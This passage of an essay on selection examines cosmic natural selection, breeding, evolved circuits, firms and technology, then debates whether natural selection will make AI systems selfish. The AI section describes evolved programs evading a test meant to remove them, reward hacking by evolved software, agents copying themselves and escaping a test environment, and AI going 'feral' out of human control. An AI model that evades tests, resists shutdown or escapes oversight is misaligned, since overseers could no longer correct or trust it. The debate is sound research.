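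The main alternative to Smolin's proposal is that we should expect to find constants that allow observers, because we could not observe a universe where observers were impossible. The physicist Steven Weinberg used this reasoning to explain the small value of the cosmological constant, which governs how empty space affects the expansion of the universe. If it were much larger, galaxies could not have formed. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) calls this "observational selection" and contrasts it with Smolin's proposal, which it describes as directly testable under certain assumptions. Like the winnowing of stars, observational selection involves no copying. It leads us to expect constants somewhere in the range that permits observers, rather than near a peak in reproduction, as repeated copying would.

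This difference makes some of Smolin's evidence less decisive. He points out that star formation requires plentiful carbon and oxygen, so constants that allow these elements also increase the number of black holes. But life as we know it needs carbon and oxygen too. To tell the two explanations apart, physicists would have to find a constant whose value could change the number of black holes without affecting observers.

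Critics have focused on the predicted peak. *On cosmic natural selection* argues that increasing the cosmological constant would produce more black holes, which would falsify the hypothesis. A universe with a positive cosmological constant expands forever, and random quantum fluctuations in its nearly empty space will occasionally create black holes. A larger constant makes these events more frequent. Counting only black holes from collapsed stars doesn't avoid the problem, because very rare fluctuations would also create stars that could collapse into black holes. The paper acknowledges, however, that an infinite future would contain infinitely many black holes, so it isn't clear how to compare one universe with another.

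Counting is also difficult for other reasons. According to *Cosmic Natural Selection*, two black holes that merge are strictly speaking only one, and a single huge black hole might have more offspring than 10²² ordinary ones. The same critique raises a rival form of reproduction called eternal inflation, in which rapidly expanding space keeps producing new universes. The expansion is so fast that these universes should greatly outnumber those born from black holes. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* replies that selection would still favor black holes among the universes born from them, whether or not those universes belong to a larger collection. That is correct, but Smolin's conclusion about our universe then requires a reason to think it was born from a black hole.

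So no one has confirmed or clearly refuted the general prediction. Critics have shown that it depends on what counts as an offspring, which has to be settled before anyone can measure a universe's fitness. The example is still useful because Smolin needed copying with slight changes to get from "some universes have more black holes" to "ours should be close to the maximum."

### Predictions with and without copying

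A person who knows only that some things last longer than others can already make a few predictions, but most of what biologists infer from natural selection requires more:

| Prediction | Does it require copying? |
|---|---|
| Durable kinds become a larger share of the things left from any one batch | No |
| The things we find have properties that allowed them to last until now | No |
| New members resemble the ones that did well | Yes, unless something else makes them alike |
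| Small improvements build up into machinery that chance would almost never produce in one step | Usually, though one lasting thing may improve if it can undo its failures |
| Some features increase the number of offspring but shorten life | Yes |

The last row shows a difference in kind between selection for offspring and selection for survival alone. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, which makes sense if selection favors features that lead to more offspring. Selection for survival alone could never favor this, because only features that help things last would be selected. Smolin's hypothesis also relies on selection for offspring, so it predicts universes with many black holes but doesn't predict that they will last especially long.

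## Firms, tools and bred organisms: does designed variation change what can be inferred?

In most of the examples so far, offspring either resembled their parents or differed from them by accident. A designer can make them differ on purpose. In the population where half the parents have trait value 1 and leave 2.2 offspring each, the other half have value 0 and leave 1.8. If a designer gives every offspring the value 1, the average trait value rises from 0.50 to 1 in a single generation.

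The selection term of the Price equation is still +0.05, because it depends only on the parents' traits and fitness. The offspring of the first half match their parents, while those of the second half exceed theirs by 1, so the transmission term is:

0.5 × 1.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45

The two terms add up to the full rise of 0.50. The selection term is a tenth of that, but this overstates selection's effect, because the average would rise by the same amount whichever parents reproduced more. If we swap the offspring numbers, so that parents with the trait leave 1.8 offspring and parents without it leave 2.2, the selection term becomes −0.05 and the transmission term becomes 0.55, which still add up to 0.50. The other form of the equation, which pairs fitness with the offspring's trait values, gives a selection term of zero in both cases.

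To explain the rise, we need to know why the designer chose the value 1. She may have noticed that parents with the trait leave more offspring. Past reproduction then explains her choice, and if parents without the trait had left more, she would have chosen 0. Or she may like the trait and would choose it even if it halved the birth rate. The equation has the same two terms in both cases, but the two designers would respond differently to a change in the environment. Once every individual has the value 1, selection has no variation left to act on, so the next change depends on what the designer wants and how well she can predict.

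This is an extreme case, because the designer controls the variation completely. People more often control only part of the process, and what we can infer depends on which part they control.

### Breeders wait for their variants

A breeder decides which animals reproduce but can't choose which variants arise. Darwin began the *Origin* with this kind of selection, and pigeons were his favorite example. The fantail has thirty or even forty tail feathers, while other pigeons have twelve or fourteen. Darwin thought that breeders usually hadn't set out to make a fantail. He argued that nobody would have had the idea before seeing a pigeon with a slightly unusual tail, and that the person who first bred from such a bird never imagined what its descendants would become.

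Selective breeding can move a flock's average far beyond its original range in ten generations. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve and a breeder lets only the top fifth of her flock reproduce. These parents will average about 1.4 standard deviations above the flock. If heritability is one half, their offspring will average 0.7 above it, so the selection term is +1.4 and the transmission term is −0.7. As long as the genetic variation doesn't run out, ten generations of this will raise the average by 7 standard deviations. In the original distribution, only about one bird in 800 billion would be that extreme.

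The breeder's preferences explain the direction of this change, so we can't expect the features to help the birds outside the aviary. But much of what biologists infer from natural selection still applies. Every intermediate bird had to hatch, survive and breed. Every useful mutation arose without regard to her plans, so we should still expect small changes and inherited flaws.

A breeder can also use some foresight. In the earlier example, allele B was useful only to individuals that also had allele A, and natural selection couldn't favor B before A had become common. A breeder who suspects the two will work well together can keep a few carriers of B and cross them with carriers of A, though only once both alleles have arisen.

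Brey's *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* (2008) plays down the difference between breeding and natural selection. Like Tyler, he points out that wild animals also make choices that affect which of them reproduce. He grants that a breeder might pair two rabbits to get young with black heads, while wild rabbits don't mate for that purpose. This difference matters for predicting the traits of the young, because only the breeder keeps selecting for the same result on purpose.

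### A circuit that nobody designed

In an evolutionary algorithm, a person writes a test, and a computer makes random changes and copies whatever scores well. Breeding also combines random variation with human selection, but a computer can run thousands of generations and record all of them. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used this method on a real electronic chip and described the experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997).

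The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells and encoded its configuration as a string of 1,800 bits. He wanted a circuit that would tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but he provided none, and many people thought the task was impossible. The tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a cell takes to respond.

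He started with 50 random strings. To score each one, he loaded it onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and measured how much the average output differed between the two frequencies. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parents chosen with a bias toward high scores, often swapping parts of the strings between pairs of parents. Each new string had an average of 2.7 mutations.

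None of the original 50 circuits could do the task. The best produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,100, it held an almost steady 5 volts for the low tone but still copied the high one. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer." The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

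Thompson tested about 250,000 configurations over 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. Testing 250,000 random configurations and keeping the best would have supplied only about 18 bits of selection, slightly less than picking one star from a million. He needed cumulative selection, which required a test that rewarded partial success. His earlier experiments failed because he scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, so slight improvements did not raise the score. This supports the expectation that undirected variation requires working intermediates, even when a person sets the goal.

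Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He searched for cells he could fix at a constant value without affecting its behavior, and was left with 32 that mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

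The circuit also depended on local conditions. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the population had been exposed to, but not when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the final population onto another part of the same chip, the previously best circuit scored about 7 percent lower. Another member of the population was within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Organisms, too, fit the conditions in which their ancestors reproduced. We would expect a conventionally designed circuit to work on any chip of that model.

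### Getting what the test rewards

Thompson's test measured nearly what he wanted, but it is easy to write one that doesn't. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. Karl Sims, for example, wanted simulated creatures to walk, so he scored them by average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, was supposed to fix a sorting routine. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list. In another experiment, one variant deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave full marks to that variant and all its competitors.

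The programs copied whatever scored well, and small random changes produce falling over more easily than walking. Calling this cheating would be misleading, because nothing in these systems represented what the researchers wanted. The same pattern appears in genes that spread by getting into more than half of their bearer's sperm. In both cases, we can predict what selection will favor from what increases the number of copies.

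Charles Ofria, who studies self-copying computer programs, found it hard to stop a population from evolving faster replication. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved that recognized them and stopped copying themselves during the test. Ofria then made the inputs match the normal environment, but programs evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

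Undirected variation also affects which solutions turn up when the test works as intended. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that drove toward a light. In the textbook design, each of two light sensors controls the wheel on the opposite side, but many of their robots instead spun toward the light in loops. They found that a very large share of the possible settings produce spinning, while the textbook design needs a delicate balance between the two wheels. An engineer can aim for a rare design, but random changes will more often produce a common one. Spinning was also more robust, because it still worked at high speeds and tolerated differences between robots.

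The collection doesn't show how often such surprises happen, because the organizers asked for surprising stories and selected from 90 submissions. An experiment that went as planned had little chance of being included. But a single case is enough to show that a person can choose the goal without being able to predict the result.

### When engineers supply the variants

Engineers usually design the variants too, which gives their products features that biologists would not expect. Thompson explains that no one could design a circuit like his evolved one on paper, because they would have to consider the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Designers therefore divide a system into parts they can understand separately, limit how the parts affect each other, and repeat this at several levels. Thompson's circuit had no such organization and contained many feedback loops.

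Designed variation allows foresight and large changes, and it also gives us a reason to expect modules with clear boundaries. That expectation depends on the limits of human understanding, because a designer who could follow more interactions at once might not need such modules.

Engineers often do better than random search, but the advantage depends on the problem. Tyler, in *Intelligent design and genetic algorithms*, recounts that Dawkins promoted evolutionary methods in 1987, partly because he thought trial and error was hard to beat on many complex problems. Tyler thinks these hopes have "pretty miserably failed to materialise." Engineers use such methods mainly when they know little about a problem except how to score an answer, and the results are often brittle or incomprehensible. Tyler accepts that thinking takes time, so a program may finish a random search before an engineer has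 decided how to begin. Thompson's experiment fits this description, since he was busy with another project while it ran.

### Do corporations evolve?

Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that corporations fall far short of evolving, although they compete, fail and occasionally produce new firms. Much of a corporation's character comes from its leading officers, and a spinoff can't get a copy of its parent's chief executive. Spinoffs do inherit something from the parent firm, but far less faithfully than organisms inherit DNA. Even if the copying were perfect, he adds, corporations have existed for so few generations that they would still be at an early stage of evolution.

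He also argues that a firm's complexity comes mostly from the people who design its changes. In biology, mutations are random and selection supplies thousands of bits of information over many generations. In business, people introduce complex changes that might take a thousand bits to describe, and bankruptcy then removes some of the firms that adopt them. If half the firms in an industry fail, survival supplies one bit. Ten such rounds supply ten bits, which is far too little to specify a logistics network or an accounting system.

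A reader objected that firms can copy each other's successful ideas without biological reproduction. Another doubted that they do this reliably, saying that few American manufacturers adopted statistical quality control, though W. Edwards Deming and others promoted it from the 1930s to the 1980s. A further reply listed things firms pass on, including employees, business methods, documents and software. Software, at least, can be copied exactly, so Yudkowsky's claim about poor inheritance is stronger for whole corporations than for some of the things they pass on.

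Evolutionary economists had already moved the focus from firms to what firms pass on. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated routines as the counterpart of genes. A routine is a settled way of doing something, such as making a product, hiring staff or setting prices. Routines can outlast the people who carry them out, and a profitable firm can use its routines on a larger scale. But firms also look for better routines when the old ones stop being profitable, so the variation in routines is at least partly deliberate.

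The amount of selection calculated with the Price equation can depend on the choice of unit. Consider a made-up industry in which firm A produces 12 units per hour of labor and firm B produces 8. Each starts with half of the workers, so the average is 10. A then grows to 60 percent of the workforce, and average productivity rises to 11.4. Both firms might have improved by one unit per hour through their own research, or A might have stayed the same while B adopted A's practices in 62.5 percent of its work, raising B's productivity to 10.5.

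| What happened | What we count | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm improves by its own research | Firms | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| B copies A's practices | Firms | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| B copies A's practices | Practices | +1.4 | 0 |

The equation gives the same result for independent research as for copying if we count firms. If we count practices instead, copying is a form of reproduction, and the growth of A's practices from 50 to 85 percent of the work accounts for the entire rise. B's managers still chose those practices because they worked, so the process resembles breeding more than natural selection. But inheritance is faithful, and improvements could accumulate if firms kept copying and adjusting the best methods.

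This answers Yudkowsky's point about inheritance but not his point about design. Selection can spread a practice through an industry even if a manager invented the entire practice in an afternoon. The manager's work would then explain the practice's internal complexity, and the way it spread would explain why it is common.

The market contributes more information when people are worse at predicting which products will succeed. If firms try a thousand equally promising products and only one survives, the market has supplied about ten bits of information. If they can identify the winner beforehand, they will make only that one, and the market will supply none. The product can be equally complex in both cases, so Yudkowsky is right that bankruptcy doesn't build complex features. But a "handful" of bits can still determine which of many complex products we use.

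### Penrose and the problem of intention

The economist Edith Penrose raised an earlier objection in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). Her targets included Armen Alchian, who had compared economic competition to natural selection. As Levallois reconstructs her argument in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, Penrose accepted analogies that only make a description more vivid. But if an analogy is meant to explain something, the two processes must be similar enough that an explanation of one at least partly explains the other. She thought biology and business failed this test because people run firms with conscious aims, such as making a profit. In her view, calling innovations chance mutations left them unexplained, and they were much easier to understand as attempts to achieve something.

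Penrose also worried that biological analogies give a firm's growth an "aura of 'naturalness'" and draw attention away from ethics and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had defended the growth of large businesses as the survival of the fittest and the working of a law of nature. His argument is another example of false transfer, since selection doesn't imply that its results are good or that people can't change them. Levallois thinks that later readers have ignored this part of her paper.

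In *Why we need a generalized Darwinism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) answer the general objection about intention. They treat intention and the inheritance of acquired characteristics as compatible with Darwinian explanation. They also argue that variation, inheritance and selection are always necessary to explain complex evolving populations, but never sufficient.

The second half of that claim is a large concession to Penrose, because someone still has to explain why people in a particular industry made the changes they did. The first half is harder to accept without qualification. In the designer example, the average rose by 0.50 whichever parents reproduced more, so the rise can be explained without selection in that population. Hodgson and Knudsen could reply, as Campbell might, that selection among earlier designers or ideas produced the designer's aims and knowledge, but that wouldn't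 explain how the current population changes.

Economists also disagree about where to begin. In an exchange that Levallois quotes, Nelson recommended studying what happens in firms and building a theory around that, rather than starting with a theory from biology. Hodgson and Knudsen replied that it is sounder to derive testable hypotheses from a theory that captures the main features of the process. Their approach could work if the hypotheses cover how variants arise, because a hypothesis that mentions only variation, inheritance and selection would fit both rows of the example that count firms.

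According to Levallois, Penrose later told Hodgson that she had revised her opinion and no longer took human deliberation as given. This is compatible with much of her original argument, because we can ask what causes people's intentions and still need those intentions to explain what a firm does.

Other critics question whether organizations form the right kind of population. Dollimore (2014) quotes Reydon and Scholz, who object to the use of "evolution" in organizational ecology, a field that studies how populations of organizations change. They argue that these populations are too unlike populations of organisms to evolve in the biological sense. Dollimore replies that supporters of generalized Darwinism aren't looking for direct analogies with biology. *In defence of generalized Darwinism* similarly accuses some critics of confusing generalization with analogy. The distinction is fair,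 but if supporters don't claim a close resemblance to biology, they can't use its more specific predictions and have to derive their own.

### Three theories of technology

Tools and machines raise the same problem, and writers have tried to solve it by choosing different units of evolution. Brey tests theories by George Basalla, Joel Mokyr and Robert Aunger against six principles of biological evolution. The three central principles are variation, heritability and differences in fitness. The other three are reproduction through genes, new variants through mutation and recombination, and blindness, meaning that neither variation nor selection depends on foresight. He calls a theory strongly analogous to biology if it has counterparts for all the central principles and at least one of the others.

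Basalla, a historian of technology, studies artifacts such as hammers and steam engines. Artifacts vary, new models resemble old ones, and people keep making some kinds while abandoning others. But people produce the variants deliberately and easily combine ideas from different kinds of artifact, so Basalla compares the process to animal breeding. Brey classes his theory as only weakly analogous to biology, because it includes only its central principles.

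Mokyr, an economic historian, focuses on techniques, since a new way of washing hands or navigating by the stars may need no new artifact. He compares a society's knowledge of the world to genes and its techniques to the bodies that genes help produce. People repeat, teach or imitate techniques that worked well. The comparison has limits, because a person can use a technique without the knowledge behind it, and that knowledge may even be lost. Techniques can also change the underlying knowledge, whereas a body has no comparable way to rewrite its genes with what it has learned. Telescopes, for example, added to astronomy, and early steam engines influenced physics.

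Aunger, who goes furthest, thinks memes and artifacts evolve together and describes inventions as random mutations of form. People try out artifacts in their minds, then in company laboratories, and finally in the market. On his account, conscious decisions play a part, but the basic process at each stage is blind variation and selection. Brey notes that this account depends on a radical theory of how minds work, and he doesn't claim to have shown that the theory is true.

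Brey rates both Mokyr's and Aunger's theories as strongly analogous to biology, based on how many of six principles they include. But the two theories support very different inferences. Mokyr accepts that people choose techniques with foresight, so we can't conclude from his theory that technology changes without foresight. Aunger denies that foresight drives the process, so his theory would support that conclusion if it were correct. For the dispute about design, whether variation is blind therefore matters more than how many of the principles a theory includes.

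Brey thinks that the principle of blindness is too strong even for biology, and he compares a product designer to an animal breeder because neither fully controls the outcome. A designer has to compromise with materials and budgets, and users may reject the finished product. But on Brey's account, designers have much more control over which variants appear than over which ones sell, while breeders mainly control which variants reproduce. This difference is important for what we can infer. If we know that a breeder produced a new feature, we should expect a history of small changes that she selected, but we shouldn't expect such a history for a designer's feature without further evidence.

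Brey proposes using different explanations for different questions. We can explain why a pan has a curved handle by saying that the designer wanted it to be easy to grip. To explain how cookware changed over a century, we also need to consider manufacturers, shops, regulations and buyers, and an evolutionary explanation may help. The two kinds of explanation can overlap. A designer may curve a handle because older curved handles sold well, without knowing why people preferred them. The handle's shape is then partly a result of selection among earlier pans. To find out how much selection contributed, we would need to know how many other shapes manufacturers tried and whether they could have predicted which would fail.

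## Will natural selection shape populations of AI systems?

People design AI systems, but they also copy them, adapt them and abandon the ones that do badly. Some researchers conclude that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and that this will make them selfish. The novelist Samuel Butler expressed the general idea in 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin*, when he predicted that machines would one day rule the world. The most discussed modern version comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

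### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish machines

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the premise about AI development with Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems will vary, because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers copy, adjust or imitate what already exists. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they usually reuse earlier architectures and data. And some systems will spread more than others, which is all he means by fitness. He compares AI systems to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which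 uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

AI systems probably meet these conditions, but the conditions are weak. Hendrycks counts any similarity between successive systems as inheritance, and he cites the Price equation in support. The equation holds even when there is no similarity, so it can't show that improvements will accumulate. Accumulation requires faithful inheritance over many generations.

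Hendrycks expects AI systems to modify their own code, perhaps thousands of times an hour, so that millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. Suppose one of a thousand competing systems has a 3 percent advantage. By the earlier formula for fixation, its descendants need about 460 generations to displace the others. This would take 230 years if each generation lasted six months, but less than half an hour at a thousand generations an hour. A larger advantage can spread in far fewer generations. If the better system doubles its numbers relative to the others each generation, 20 generations are enough, or ten years at six months each. Selection could therefore spread one very useful feature at the pace of commercial releases, but at that pace it couldn't build a complex feature out of many small advantages.

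The premise about selfishness relies on examples from biology. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because this makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. Cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young. Hendrycks calls such behavior selfish because it spreads the animal's own genetic information at the expense of others, whether or not the animal intends this.

Hendrycks expects competition to reward similar behavior in AI systems. If one business agent is told never to break the law and another is told not to get caught, the second has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so it will sometimes earn more. Competitors then feel pressure to use agents like it. When the agents go months without an obvious mistake, managers stop checking their work, set them vaguer goals and let them use bank accounts. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because others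 will sell less scrupulous agents. Animals evolve to help relatives and exchange favors, but Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect people from systems that surpass them in every way.

The word "selfish" is too broad in this argument. Hendrycks applies it to many cases in which an AI system takes over someone's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also applies it to AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors. In this sense, a spreadsheet program that spreads because it replaces bookkeepers is selfish too. The alarming conclusion is about systems that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off, but a system can spread widely without doing any of these. In Hendrycks's own example, browsers gained users by adding features people wanted, such as pop-up blockers.

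### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. In *The Selfish Machine* they point out that dog breeding meets them too, but has often produced the opposite of selfishness. People kill many dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, so meek and obedient dogs leave more offspring. Hendrycks writes in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. That is true when we ask whether the conditions hold, but the distinction matters for which traits will spread, because the breeder's preferences can reverse the sign of the selection term.

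Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been fully domesticated. OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release as GPT-5. GPT-4 didn't make slightly different copies of itself and let them compete. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

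Hendrycks could answer that competition keeps companies from choosing freely what to select. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines, regulators set standards and courts make companies pay for accidents. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, led to costly settlements that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

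The airline comparison shows that competition need not reduce safety, but passengers have an unusually direct interest in safety. A company that buys a law-breaking agent may profit while the harm falls on strangers. Selection will favor lawful agents only if buyers can tell them from law-breaking ones and have a reason to care, which depends on regulation and liability. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, which fail in fewer and better-understood ways. They also compare the makers of today's opaque AI systems to early plant breeders, who knew nothing about DNA and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

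A capable AI system might also work out which traits its developers select for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is nearly circular, since a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. But Ofria's self-copying programs had no goals or understanding, yet they evolved to stop copying themselves during the test meant to remove fast replicators. Selection can therefore produce behavior that works like deception without any prior selfishness.

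Ofria's programs copied themselves whenever he was not testing them, an advantage that commercial models lack. If people make every copy, evading a test helps a system spread only when it leads people to copy that system more. This could happen. Hendrycks notes that a product can gain users by merely appearing useful, and a developer who can't tell good answers from persuasive ones may select for persuasion.

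Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could take over if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and the copies varied. They call this "going feral" and think it would be a grave danger. They add that intelligent feral systems might plan their own evolution, so escaping human control would not necessarily make selection blind. This is plausible for the changes each system makes to itself. But if thousands of such systems compete, none decides which lineages will grow, just as no single firm decides which firms in its industry will survive.

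### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels examine how such a change could come about. They define evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution." They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment, much as Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral systems. Müller and his colleagues think evolvable AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence.

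Their evidence for the ecosystem scenario includes Tierra, a virtual computer inhabited by short programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Its creator, the biologist Thomas Ray, started it with a single program. Parasites evolved, then programs immune to them, then parasites that got around the immunity. Other programs evolved that exploited the parasites and drove them extinct. The remaining programs could reproduce only in cooperative groups, which cheats eventually invaded.

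*The artificial life lesson* contrasts these parasites with the tricks that GenProg found, such as a program that met a limit on computing time by sleeping forever. GenProg's programs exploited a badly written test. No one had specified a goal in Tierra, so a better test would not have prevented its parasites, and this makes Tierra better evidence about unsupervised copying. Tierra is weaker evidence about large AI models, because Ray's programs could run only on his virtual machine and were small enough to copy very easily, whereas a large model needs a lot of expensive hardware.

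The two scenarios can also mix. Cicala (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, set tasks for a population of programs in which self-copying could arise spontaneously. The tasks changed how the programs copied themselves, and the copying in turn changed how the population's ability to solve the tasks evolved. Whoever sets the tasks for such a population therefore controls only part of what selection favors.

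Müller and colleagues' most contested example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Improvements in coding can also make an agent better at modifying itself. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are moving toward the ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees, because people wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He seems right about the present system, whose selection is still a form of breeding even though its variation is automatic and open-ended.

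Müller and his coauthors recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under centralized human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute where Szathmáry works, reports that they think this control must be "absolute and complete" because partial control can make the problem worse, as it does when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. If defenders delete 99.9 percent of a million self-copying agents, the remaining thousand can restore the population in ten doublings. The next purge will work just as well if those thousand survived by luck, but less well if they survived because of a trait their copies inherit.

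### How close is the danger?

Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or on purpose, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about how soon this will happen and how bad it would be.

They argue that many people already control the copying of AI systems. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone with suitable hardware can copy and modify it. The original developer may select for docility, but platforms that use the model may select for engagement or evading filters, and adversaries may select for offensive capability. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced very different crops and breeds, so he expects many selectors to make a single selfish type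 of AI less likely.

Diverse preferences favor different features, but some features could help a system spread under nearly all of those preferences. Users who want a tutor, a companion or an accountant may all keep the assistant that is hardest to give up, so this feature could become common even if none of them wants it. Boudry would probably call this unconscious breeding, which Darwin also described. The name doesn't matter much, because the result could be an assistant that almost no one would have chosen deliberately.

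Researchers also disagree about whether selecting AI systems for intelligence makes them harder to control. People breed animals for traits like milk or fur, which don't have this effect, but Müller and colleagues point out that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program has no information about its developers or its off switch, as *The Selfish Machine* itself points out. The paper also argues that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that do understand their own situation, so chess programs are weak evidence about how hard those systems would be to control.

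In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders can judge complex systems only by their outward behavior, so they will miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of finding no such failure, while a million real uses will produce around ten. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts some risk here but notes that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years. But a dog breeder's mistakes usually affect one litter at a time.

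The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other machines to do so. Müller and his coauthors acknowledge that these abilities didn't evolve, but a system that can copy itself with heritable differences could start the ecosystem scenario. A reader of Boudry's essay mentioned the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reader described the agents' behavior, including their use of many short-lived sandboxes, as a strategy for self-preservation and replication. The incident is good evidence that agents can act outside human control, but it would be evidence of evolution only if some variants left more copies than others and passed on the features responsible.

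The two sides also interpret deceptive behavior differently. Boudry argues that a language model only appears to deceive, because it continues the kinds of stories that people wrote, and its propagation doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. *Instrumental succession* likewise explains apparent self-preservation as imitation of human behavior in the training data. If so, existing examples don't show that selection has produced selfish drives. But selection can later favor a behavior that began as imitation, just as it can favor a mutation that arose for reasons unrelated to its benefits.

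If AI systems did go feral, Boudry would expect an arms race that neither side permanently wins, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and decades of computer viruses have not caused a true catastrophe. He also thinks domesticated AI systems could help to hunt the feral ones. But the record of computer viruses is less reassuring than it looks. Most of them copy themselves without producing new variants, which is why *The Selfish Machine* lists them as marginal cases of natural selection. Human programmers have had to write most of the improvements, and a population that improved itself might be much harder to contain.

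### Humans and AI as a single unit

The biologist Paul Rainey has proposed that humans and AI systems could become parts of one evolving unit. Everyone else in this dispute so far has treated them as separate populations. Things that had reproduced independently have become parts of a larger individual before, as when genes joined to form chromosomes, one microbe came to live permanently inside another, and single cells formed animals.

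*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* separates transitions in individuality from changes in how information is stored and passed on. Writing changed how people pass on knowledge, but it didn't produce a new unit of selection made of people and books. AI could affect culture as much as writing did without joining humans in one individual. AI also differs from the partners in earlier transitions because people built it as a tool and it had no independent history of reproduction.

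Such a unit would need to produce more units of the same kind. Acacias and their ants don't, because they reproduce separately. Mitochondria, the descendants of the microbe that moved into another cell, do pass from mother to child in the egg. Something similar might happen if each family passed its AI assistant on to its children, along with everything the assistant had learned. If some assistants helped families raise more children, selection could act on the combination of family and assistant. If children instead picked a new assistant from a shop, the combination would not be inherited.

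This possibility changes what selection would favor. An assistant that could spread only through the family's children would lose copies by harming the family, but one that could also spread from household to household might do well even if it harmed each family that used it, as a virus does. Selection would also be slow. At 25 years per human generation, a thousand years is only 40 generations, and the assistants would probably change many times within each one. Rainey's proposal is therefore more useful for describing a possible long-term outcome than for predicting the next few decades.

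### Can design switch selection off?

Evolution needs new variants, so one way to try to stop it is to copy AI systems perfectly. Cells correct most of their copying errors, and computers can do much better. A developer can calculate a short digital fingerprint of a file and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy. With a 256-bit fingerprint, a randomly damaged copy has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing. The encrypted nanodevices that Yudkowsky described relied on the same general idea.

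This prevents copying errors but not selection between models that already differ. More importantly, copying errors are not the main source of variation among AI systems. People fine-tune models, merge them and connect them to new tools. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also cite an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. Two agents with identical weights can diverge this way, and copying an agent along with its memory passes the differences on.

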